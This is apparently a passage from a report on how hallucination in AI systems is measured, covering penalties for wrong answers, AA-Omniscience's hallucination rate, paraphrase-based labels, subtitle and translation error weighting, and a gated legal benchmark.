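Some wrong answers result from miscalculation or strict grading rather than a failure of memory. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of Arabic questions, asks for three consecutive integers that add up to 96. A model that gets this wrong has miscalculated, but a confident wrong answer still counts as a hallucination. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), another knowledge test, has grading instructions that mark "1.5" as incorrect when the expected software version is "1.5.0".

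The rate also depends heavily on which facts the test asks about. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a *Nature* paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyse models trained only to predict text. They prove that for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, such a model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear repeatedly. The proof covers a simplified setting, and later training can teach a model to abstain, but a test of birthdays will clearly produce a higher rate than a test of capitals.

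### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If p is the probability that the model's best guess is right, then:

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Over 10,000 questions about unknown birthdays, a model that always guessed would collect about 27 points, and a model that always abstained would collect none. Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining if a question has a finite number of possible answers, because one of the answers must be right and so at least one has a probability above zero.

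The effect is large on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. If GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it could not answer.

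These shares vary between runs. In 2025, OpenAI reported that what appears to be the same model abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and answered 26% incorrectly. o4-mini has the higher accuracy in both sets of figures.

Kalai and colleagues also found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores chat responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6. The researchers argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh this scoring, because developers choose models and training methods by the main benchmarks.

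One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate. Calibration error does not measure hallucination either, because a model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect score of zero.

### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to score a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the penalty. The expected score for guessing is then:

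p − L × (1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L), a value Kalai and colleagues call the correctness threshold, t. A model gets the best expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is above t.

| Penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which is the scale for L = 3.

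A very small penalty changes the ranking on SimpleQA. With L = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. The two models tie at an L of about 0.08, so deducting one point for every twelve wrong answers removes o4-mini's lead.

A model's total score is negative when the share of its answers that are correct is below t. With that penalty for wrong answers, the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

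Kalai and colleagues trace the idea of error penalties to work from 1970. The penalty L is hard to choose because the harm done by a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A single penalty also treats all wrong answers as equally harmful.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers have usually done so without telling the model the scoring rule. A model trained to be cautious then loses points on accuracy tests, and a model trained to guess loses points on tests with penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. The instruction is to make a best guess if there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 1, it can be to abstain when the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, so that a good score requires both knowledge and caution at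 the right times.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models from 2025 and a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the first answer stands. If not, the response becomes "I don't know".

The researchers first used the ordinary questions, with no scoring rule in them. The published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

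| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy alone would reject it.

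Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question and tested penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. These are the average scores per question for the two lower penalties:

| Model | L = 0, no check | L = 0, with check | L = 1, no check | L = 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
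| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now improves every score, and the researchers report the same result at L = 3 and L = 9. They conclude that open rubrics encourage developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination.

The result at L = 0 is weaker support for this than it looks, because the check there is a different procedure. Abstaining can't help when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from choosing between two attempts and are not evidence about abstention. Penalties alone are enough to reward the check, since at L = 1 it improved all four scores even when the question did not mention the penalty. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.05 to 0.28.

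The same experiment gives clearer evidence of other benefits of stating the rule. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the ordinary questions. When it was instructed to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, closing most of its gap with GPT-5 and Grok 4. Accuracy under an open rubric is therefore a fairer measure of how much a model can recall. Stating a penalty of 1 raised the scores of all four models without any check, with Grok 4's rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

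The models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9. At L = 9, each model was instructed to answer only if it was more than 90% confident, but fewer than 90% of the answers it gave were right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions are more realistic, because users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model trained on open rubrics could learn to abstain only when a question includes a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. The experiment can't rule this out, because it changed the instructions to existing models without training new ones. A developer who adopted open rubrics would still need to count wrong answers to ordinary questions.

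The scoring also has only three categories, none of them specifically for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1962". The researchers say evaluations should eventually handle such answers too.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, accepted the argument against accuracy and built a benchmark with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept difficult ones with a single short answer. They note that using GPT-5 may favour OpenAI's models.

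The prompt tells the model to admit it when it does not know the answer, because that is better than giving a wrong one. It does not state the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open. A second model then grades each response. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in millions of British thermal units per ton, and the correct answer is 24.8. The possible grades are:

- Correct: "24.8".
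- Partly correct: "25", which is accurate but not precise enough.
- Incorrect: "28.0".
- Not attempted: the model says it is not certain of the value.

A response that admits ignorance and then offers a guess counts as not attempted, even if the guess is right. In an example from the grading instructions, a model says it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Carl Ginet, but the response gets neither credit nor a penalty.

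The benchmark reports accuracy and two other figures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model that declines every question gets 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in November 2025. Even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, and would rank above one that always declined.

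### The denominator effect

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it does not get right. Many readers mistake it for the share of all answers that are wrong.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version of the benchmark, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The difference between these figures means it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%, even though it ranked first. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

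Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the original 2025 test, answered far fewer questions. Its hallucination rate was only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. The hallucination rate applies to the 84% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions.

The table adds three other models from 2025 and a third denominator, the number of answers the model gave. Some figures are published, and the rest are calculated from the formulas. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

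| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Net score | Hallucination rate | Incorrect share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | 49% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Always declines | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% | – |

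Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the five real models, but when it answers, it is wrong more often than any of the others. Fable has more than twice Haiku's hallucination rate but gives about half as many incorrect answers per question. The difference in test versions does not explain Fable's advantage, because Fable took version 1.1, which dropped questions that had become too easy and on which most models score lower.

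A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. A new version correctly answers 30 of the questions that the old one declined and responds to the rest as before. With the same 20 wrong answers, its hallucination rate is 20/30, or 67%, although its net score has risen from 20 to 50.

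The hallucination rate is still useful for estimating how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, but each model's rate is calculated on a different set of questions. The denominator contains only the hardest fifth of the test for Fable and most of the test for Haiku, including many questions that other models can answer. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models fail to answer correctly.

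Very small models can do well on this measure because they have so little knowledge. The lowest hallucination rates Artificial Analysis lists are 4% for two versions of Gemini 4 and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates 1.7 billion parameters. On the older version of the test, it listed a model of about a billion parameters first, with a rate of 1%. OpenAI's explanation for how this can happen is that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to determine whether that knowledge is enough to answer.

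The low rates of the Gemini models are more impressive. A hallucination rate of 4% means that they answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 12% for Fable. Fable, at different settings, had the three highest net scores. The lowest of these was 64, so the Gemini models' accuracy can't have been much above 65%. Users who need to avoid wrong answers might still prefer a Gemini model, although Fable answers more questions correctly. If the scoring deducted nine points for each wrong answer instead of one, Fable would score −29 with 79% of its answers correct and 12% wrong, unless it became more cautious when told about the penalty.

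The same denominator also confuses people who write about the benchmark. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of the same total, because they add to 142%. Under the benchmark's own definition, the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions not answered correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article reports.

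Scores from the two versions of the test are not directly comparable. On the older version, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which implies that it answered 24% of the questions incorrectly and had a hallucination rate of 73%. Fable 5.2 gave half as many incorrect answers on a harder set of questions, so some of the improvement is probably real. The hallucination rate fell by much less, from 73% to 57%, because the number of questions not answered correctly also fell.

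### Hedged answers

AA-Omniscience separates admissions of ignorance from wrong answers. HalluScore also separates wrong answers that express doubt from other wrong answers, much as the annotators of the Halluscoring competition did. If a model says it does not know, or gives a wrong answer with clear hesitation, the annotators record an error but not a hallucination. Vague appeals to common opinion, such as "many people believe", do not count as hesitation.

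The benchmark has 827 questions in Arabic, and human annotators labelled the responses of 17 models. They used three kinds of hallucination:

- Factual: the answer contradicts established knowledge, or the model makes up an answer to a question that has none.
- Faithfulness: the answer misinterprets the question.
- Partial: the main answer is right, but the model adds false or unsupported details.

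GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25.2% of all responses, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 33.0%. Noon, an Arabic model, had the highest at 85.0%. Specialising in Arabic did not help much, since all four Arabic models had rates above 68%.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Alansari and Luqman chose questions that cause hallucinations. They tested 1,153 candidate questions on the 17 models and dropped every question on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more that targeted the same weaknesses. Many, such as one about when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule, contain a false assumption.

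Partial hallucinations are the closest of the three to fabrication, because the model adds details that nobody asked for. They were rare, perhaps because the prompt asked for short answers without details. The paper reports rates of 0.00% to 0.04%, but a single response out of 827 would be 0.12%, so the figures are probably proportions, equivalent to 0% to 4%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 25 words per answer and had a figure of 0.03, compared with 8 words and 0.01 for GPT-5. Longer answers leave more room for false details, but such small rates from a few models are weak evidence of a trend.

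Few researchers separate confident errors from hedged ones. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025:

| Definition of hallucination | Papers |
|---|---|
| Any factual error | 36 |
| Confident error | 32 |
| Output unfaithful to a source | 19 |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 |

They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work made this distinction.

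### Asking the same question ten ways

Kim and colleagues try to divide confident errors further by finding out whether a model can answer the question at all. They ask the original question and, if the response is not correct, ask it again with different wording, instructions and randomness settings. None of the changes may add a hint. The question then gets one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets a correct answer.
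- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets a correct answer, and the model expresses doubt or declines at least once.
- Confabulation: every version gets a wrong answer without any expression of doubt.

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know it was Noah. The researchers use "confabulation" for errors that persist because the knowledge is missing or inaccessible. They count semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations, but not expressions of uncertainty.

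The full procedure uses 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five randomness settings. To reduce the computation, Kim and colleagues checked how many paraphrases were necessary. The labels from about ten agreed well with those from all 30 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). They recommend ten paraphrases with little or no randomness, and advise researchers to check on their own data that the labels have stabilised.

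The labels depend strongly on the instructions. The researchers tested two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and a trivia collection. Three of the instructions asked only for an answer. A fourth asked for the most likely answer but told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Adding that one instruction changed the labels dramatically:

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
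|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and one that invites "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations disappeared, but the answers to the original questions had not changed. The label describes a model's responses to all versions of a question, so it can misdescribe the answer that a user would receive. Suppose the question asks for someone's birthday:

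| Response to the original question | Responses to the other versions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | All wrong dates | Confabulation |
| Wrong date | One "I don't know", the rest wrong dates | Expressed uncertainty |
| Wrong date | One correct date, the rest wrong | Semantic illusion |
| "I don't know" | One correct date, the rest wrong | Semantic illusion |

In the second row, the user gets a confident wrong date, but the response is labeled as expressing uncertainty, so it does not count as a hallucination. In the fourth row, the user gets an honest admission of ignorance, which counts as a hallucination under the formal definition. To measure what users receive, an evaluator should label the original response first and use the rephrasing test only to investigate the confident errors.

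Confabulation also differs from fabrication, because the label can apply both to a model that repeats a popular myth from its training under every wording and to a model that has no information and invents a new answer each time. Recording whether the wrong answers agree with each other would help separate the two cases. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, which looks much more like invention than a false belief learned in training.

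### What hallucination detectors find

The labels are more useful for testing methods that claim to detect or correct hallucinations. Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 of them, which saw only the original questions. Seven of the detectors estimate how uncertain a model is. These are their average results, with the labels from both sets of instructions:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
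|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, "I don't know" invited | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at finding expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not count as hallucination. A detector can therefore score well on a test that counts every incorrect response as a hallucination by flagging responses in which the model already admitted doubt. Anyone evaluating a detector should remove those responses first or report them separately.

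When the instructions invited "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. This figure is uncertain, because only 4% of the incorrect responses were in that group and results varied widely across the seven methods (a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points). With the answer-only instructions, the detectors missed confabulations and semantic illusions about equally often. Methods that use a model's internal states detected confabulations better than methods that use its wording, which makes sense because a confident answer contains no words of doubt.

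Correction methods showed a larger and more consistent difference. With the answer-only instructions, methods based on uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since an error that persists through every rewording is likely to persist through other simple fixes. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears for methods that never reword the question.

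They recommend trying paraphrases before adding a search tool, because an error that disappears after rewording may not require one. In their audit, 11% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge without testing whether they did.

A correct answer to one paraphrase does not prove that the model knows the fact. For a typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt would be right at least once 40% of the time in ten attempts and 79% of the time in thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give away the answer, but that check does not rule out lucky guesses. Requiring several correct answers instead of one would make the test stricter.

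The labels therefore depend on how many versions of the question an evaluator tries. Trying more versions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not back, because a single correct answer rules out confabulation. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of errors for which the model lacks accessible knowledge. Rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of paraphrases and the same instructions, including any invitation for the model to say that it did not know.

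## Weighting by severity and combining with accuracy

A plain count of fabrications treats a stray "okay" the same as an invented diagnosis. Evaluators can correct this by weighting each error by the harm it could do, as subtitling and translation researchers have long done. They must also decide whether to report fabrication separately or combine it with accuracy in one score. The choice can change which system ranks first, and a combined score can hide how much a system fabricates, just as accuracy alone can.

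### The NER model

*Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) describes respeaking, a common way of making live subtitles for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers. A subtitler listens to the programme and repeats it to a speech recogniser, which turns the words into subtitles. Subtitlers often drop repetitions and fillers to keep up, and word error rate penalises every cut. In one example, removing "well, you know" and similar phrases lowers word accuracy to 52%, although the meaning is intact.

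The NER model, which Romero-Fresco introduced in 2011, has a person grade the errors by their effect on meaning:

accuracy = (N − E − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles. E is the total deduction for edition errors, which come from the subtitler's choices, such as leaving out a sentence or paraphrasing it wrongly. R is the total deduction for recognition errors, which mostly happen when the software mishears. Harmless cuts cost nothing, and every other error costs 0.25, 0.5 or 1. These examples come from Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker and from Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*:

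| Grade | Deduction | Speaker | Subtitle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: the meaning is still clear | 0.25 | Four people are still missing | For people are still missing |
| Standard: the viewer loses information | 0.5 | He's a valuable asset | He's a buy you a bull asset |
| Serious: the subtitle is plausible but false | 1 | He never talks to Rudy | He never talks dirty |

If 500 words of subtitles contain four minor errors, two standard errors and one serious error, the deductions total 3 and the accuracy is 99.4%. Subtitles need at least 98% to pass, a threshold based on tests with viewers.

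Serious errors get the full deduction because viewers who cannot hear the sound cannot detect them. One viewer in an early study said of such subtitles that "they are not errors, but lies". "Buy you a bull" is obviously wrong, but "He never talks dirty" looks like an ordinary sentence.

The Canadian broadcasting regulator's version of the model, set out in CRTC (2019), makes this reasoning explicit. Evaluators first check whether a subtitle conveys the full meaning without interrupting the reader. If it doesn't, they ask whether it presents false but understandable information, and deduct 1 if so. If not, they ask whether the viewer lost meaning. They deduct 0.5 for losing the main idea of a sentence, even though viewers may not notice that loss either. The model therefore penalizes false information more heavily than missing information.

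A serious error can be a misreading, such as "He never talks dirty", or an omission. In another of Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker's examples, a speaker says that the big question is the US and whether it is about to slip into recession. The subtitle leaves out "the US and", so it seems to be about a recession in the UK, which the speaker had just mentioned. An evaluator would also deduct 1 for the invented ending "with your results" in the message about the nurse. To find out how much of the harm comes from invention, the evaluator has to record the kind of error as well as its grade.

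The final percentage can also hide serious errors. A 98% threshold allows one serious error for every 50 words if there are no other mistakes. One captioning company told the CRTC that the scoring was too lenient and asked for a 99% threshold, but the regulator kept the international standard of 98%.

*Fit for What Purpose?* (Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen, 2025) applied the model to Lexi, an automatic captioning system. Its English captions averaged 99.03%, or 98.56% when the evaluators also counted wrongly identified speakers. Only 0.8% of the errors were serious, compared with about 5% in earlier studies of live captions. The one English clip that failed, a podcast with several speakers, scored 97.37%. It had 199 minor, 33 standard and 2 serious errors, for a total deduction of 68.25. Removing both serious errors would have raised its score to only about 97.45%, because most of the deduction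 came from minor errors such as wrong punctuation.

### Additions in translation

Translation evaluators use a similar scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A professional translator marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. One category is addition, which *Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) defines as information "not present in the source". MQM therefore records additions, at least in principle, while NER leaves them out.

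The addition category does not cover every fabrication. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full list of MQM errors puts "MT hallucination" under mistranslation. Invented text that replaces part of the source can therefore fall into the same category as a badly chosen word, much as word alignment counts invented words as substitutions.

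*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the weights that many translation researchers now use. A minor error adds 1 point to the penalty, or 0.1 if it is a punctuation error, and a major error adds 5. A segment (usually a sentence) that is too garbled to analyse gets a penalty of 25. Annotators mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment with ten major fabrications gets the same penalty as one with five.

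The researchers had professional translators mark errors in news translations by people and by machines. These are the average penalties per segment:

| | English–German, human | English–German, machine | Chinese–English, human | Chinese–English, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.83 | 2.41 | 3.53 | 5.33 |
| Additions only | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.110 | 0.025 |
| Additions as a share of the total | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |

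The human translators did much better overall than the machines but had higher penalties for additions. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the translators sometimes added words to make a sentence read better. Doubling the machines' additions would have raised their total penalties by 1% or less. Anyone looking for fabrication in MQM data therefore needs the figures for each category, because fabrication barely affects the total.

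The weights have little to do with measured harm. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with the ability to tell systems apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) also chose its weights by comparing the stability of rankings. The best of four sets of weights had a rank correlation of only 0.27, and the others were close to 0.05.

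Other researchers use steeper scales. The English–Irish study gave major errors a weight of 10. *LQM* (2026) adds a critical grade with a weight of 25, which Freitag and colleagues had left out because they expected annotators to disagree about it. *LQM* then divides the total penalty by the number of words:

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / words), with a minimum of 0

If an invented sentence is rated a critical error, it lowers the score of a 25-word translation from 100 to 0, but that of a 500-word translation only from 100 to 95.

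### Whether severity labels are stable

Barański and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade the hallucinations in HALAS, their collection of difficult clips from earnings calls, as minor (little effect), moderate (partly obstructs the meaning or shifts the context) or severe (contradicts or changes the meaning). Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3 mostly produced minor insertions, but more than 25% of their hallucinations were severe. For Whisper large-v2 and both versions of Canary, more than 38% were severe. Moderate hallucinations were the least common for every recogniser.

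The share of hallucinations that are severe can distinguish systems with similar hallucination rates. Parakeet hallucinated on 33.7% of clips and Canary-1B on 33.6%. If their severe shares are close to the published minimums and each affected clip has one hallucination, about 8% of Parakeet's transcripts and about 13% of Canary-1B's contain a severe hallucination.

There is limited evidence that the labels are reliable. GPT-4o mini graded each hallucination five times, and the researchers took the majority label. The five runs agreed well (Fleiss' kappa above 0.79), but the model could have made the same mistakes each time, and the paper reports no comparison with human grades. There is some reason to want one, since only 30% of the Whisper large-v3 transcripts that GPT-4o mini flagged for hallucinations contained any.

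People also disagree about severity. Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists differ on where an error begins, which category it belongs to and how severe it is. They attribute this to the nature of language rather than a lack of skill, and they find that linguists agree more closely on totals over longer samples. Training also improves agreement. In the Canadian trial of NER, evaluators with only three hours of training gave inconsistent scores, so the organisers had Romero-Fresco train and certify them. The regulator now requires certified evaluators.

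Annotators who agree on a total score may still disagree on the serious errors. In a British study for the regulator Ofcom, annotators' NER scores differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In 1,000 words of subtitles, that difference equals a deduction of 1 point, which could come from four missing commas or from one false statement that an annotator overlooked.

A fixed rule avoids disagreement about the severity grade. *AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) studies speech synthesis, where a model may skip, repeat or invent words when reading text aloud. It counts a recording as severe if at least four content words are affected (words such as "the" are ignored). Its training method lowered the overall rate from 15.0% to 11.3% and the severe rate from 1.4% to 0.6%, although the severe rates are only ten and four recordings out of 706. The rule is easy to repeat, but it measures the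 amount of error rather than the harm. One wrong digit in a phone number would not count as severe, even though the listener could not make the call.

None of these scales covers every kind of harm. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, also looked for violent language and false authority in Whisper's fabricated text. A practical approach is to use a few grades, define them with examples from the intended use, and publish the count for each grade so that readers can apply their own weights.

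### Three systems under four methods

Suppose three systems, called Scattered, Clustered and Brief, write 100 reports each. Every report should contain ten facts from its source, so each system has 1,000 facts to report. Scattered covers the most facts but puts one serious fabrication in each of 20 reports. Clustered produces more than 20 serious fabrications, but all of them are in five reports on difficult sources. Brief writes little and seldom invents anything.

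| | Scattered | Clustered | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts reported correctly | 950 | 900 | 700 |
| Minor fabrications | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Serious fabrications | 20 | 30 | 2 |
| Reports with a serious fabrication | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The evaluator could combine these figures in four ways:

- **Separate columns:** report coverage (the share of facts reported correctly) and serious fabrications side by side.
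- **Weighted sum:** subtract 1 for each minor fabrication and 5 for each serious one from the number of correct facts, then divide by 1,000.
- **Gate:** give each report credit for its correct facts, but no credit at all if it contains a serious fabrication.
- **Plot:** put coverage on one axis and serious fabrications on the other, and rule out any system that another beats on both.

| Method | Scattered | Clustered | Brief | Best |
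|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate column for coverage | 95% | 90% | 70% | Scattered |
| Separate column for serious fabrications | 20 | 30 | 2 | Brief |
| Weighted sum | 81.0% | 73.0% | 68.0% | Scattered |
| Gate | 76.0% | 85.5% | 68.6% | Clustered |
| Plot | 95%, 20 | 90%, 30 | 70%, 2 | Scattered or Brief |

Each system comes first under at least one method, but the results differ most for Clustered. It comes first under the gate because the gate counts affected reports, and Clustered has only five. It is also the only system the plot rules out, because Scattered covers more facts with fewer serious fabrications. A hospital that discards any report with a serious error might reasonably prefer Clustered, provided someone can find those reports. If the plot showed affected reports instead of fabrications, it would not rule out any of the three systems.

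The ranking depends on the weight given to serious fabrications. With a weight of 10, as in the English–Irish study, Scattered comes first, with 71% against 67% for Brief. With the weight of 25 that *LQM* gives critical errors, Brief comes first, with 64% against 41% for Scattered. The ranking changes at a weight of about 12, and the data give no basis for choosing a weight above or below that.

A weighted sum can also give the same score to systems that fail in different ways. A fourth system that reported 810 facts and invented nothing would score 81.0%, the same as Scattered with its 60 fabrications. Word error rate has this problem too, as does any score that adds different errors together. Severity weights make the sum fairer, but a reader still cannot recover the number of fabrications from it. This is also true of SHALLOW's lexical score, which gives insertions more weight than substitutions.

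Weighted sums are still useful when someone has to choose one system and can estimate how much harm each error does. A simple example is the net score in AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis publishes alongside accuracy and a hallucination rate.

Medical and document tests commonly report their measures in separate columns. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues reported separate rates for hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes, and recorded how many of the hallucinations were fabricated. In 2026, Roig tested models on questions about documents and reported a fabrication rate, the share of facts found, and an overall accuracy that combines the two. Separate columns don't show which model is best overall, so readers often look at only one of them.

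### A gate for legal work

Artificial Analysis uses a gate in a test of AI agents on legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes a sample task, in which an agent reviews eight contracts and other documents for a fictional $458 million takeover and drafts a memo for the deal team and board. The memo is graded on 57 criteria and gets credit only if it meets all of them.

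The first version, in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), used this all-or-nothing rule without a check for hallucinations. Harvey then found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations were a primary factor in which documents lawyers preferred. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, therefore checks every document the agent writes against the sources. A single "material" hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the score for the task to zero. The benchmark counts minor hallucinations separately, and they do not affect the score. Because these grades describe the harm, a material hallucination could be a misread clause as well as an invented one.

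The test has 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law, and three AI judges grade each document. These are the results for five of the leading models in early December 2026:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
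| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Among the 15 highest-scoring entries, Muse Spark meets the most criteria, but it has 28 times as many material hallucinations as GPT-6.2 Astra. A law firm that chose by criteria alone would pick the model with the most material hallucinations among these five. The gated score puts GPT-6.2 Astra well ahead.

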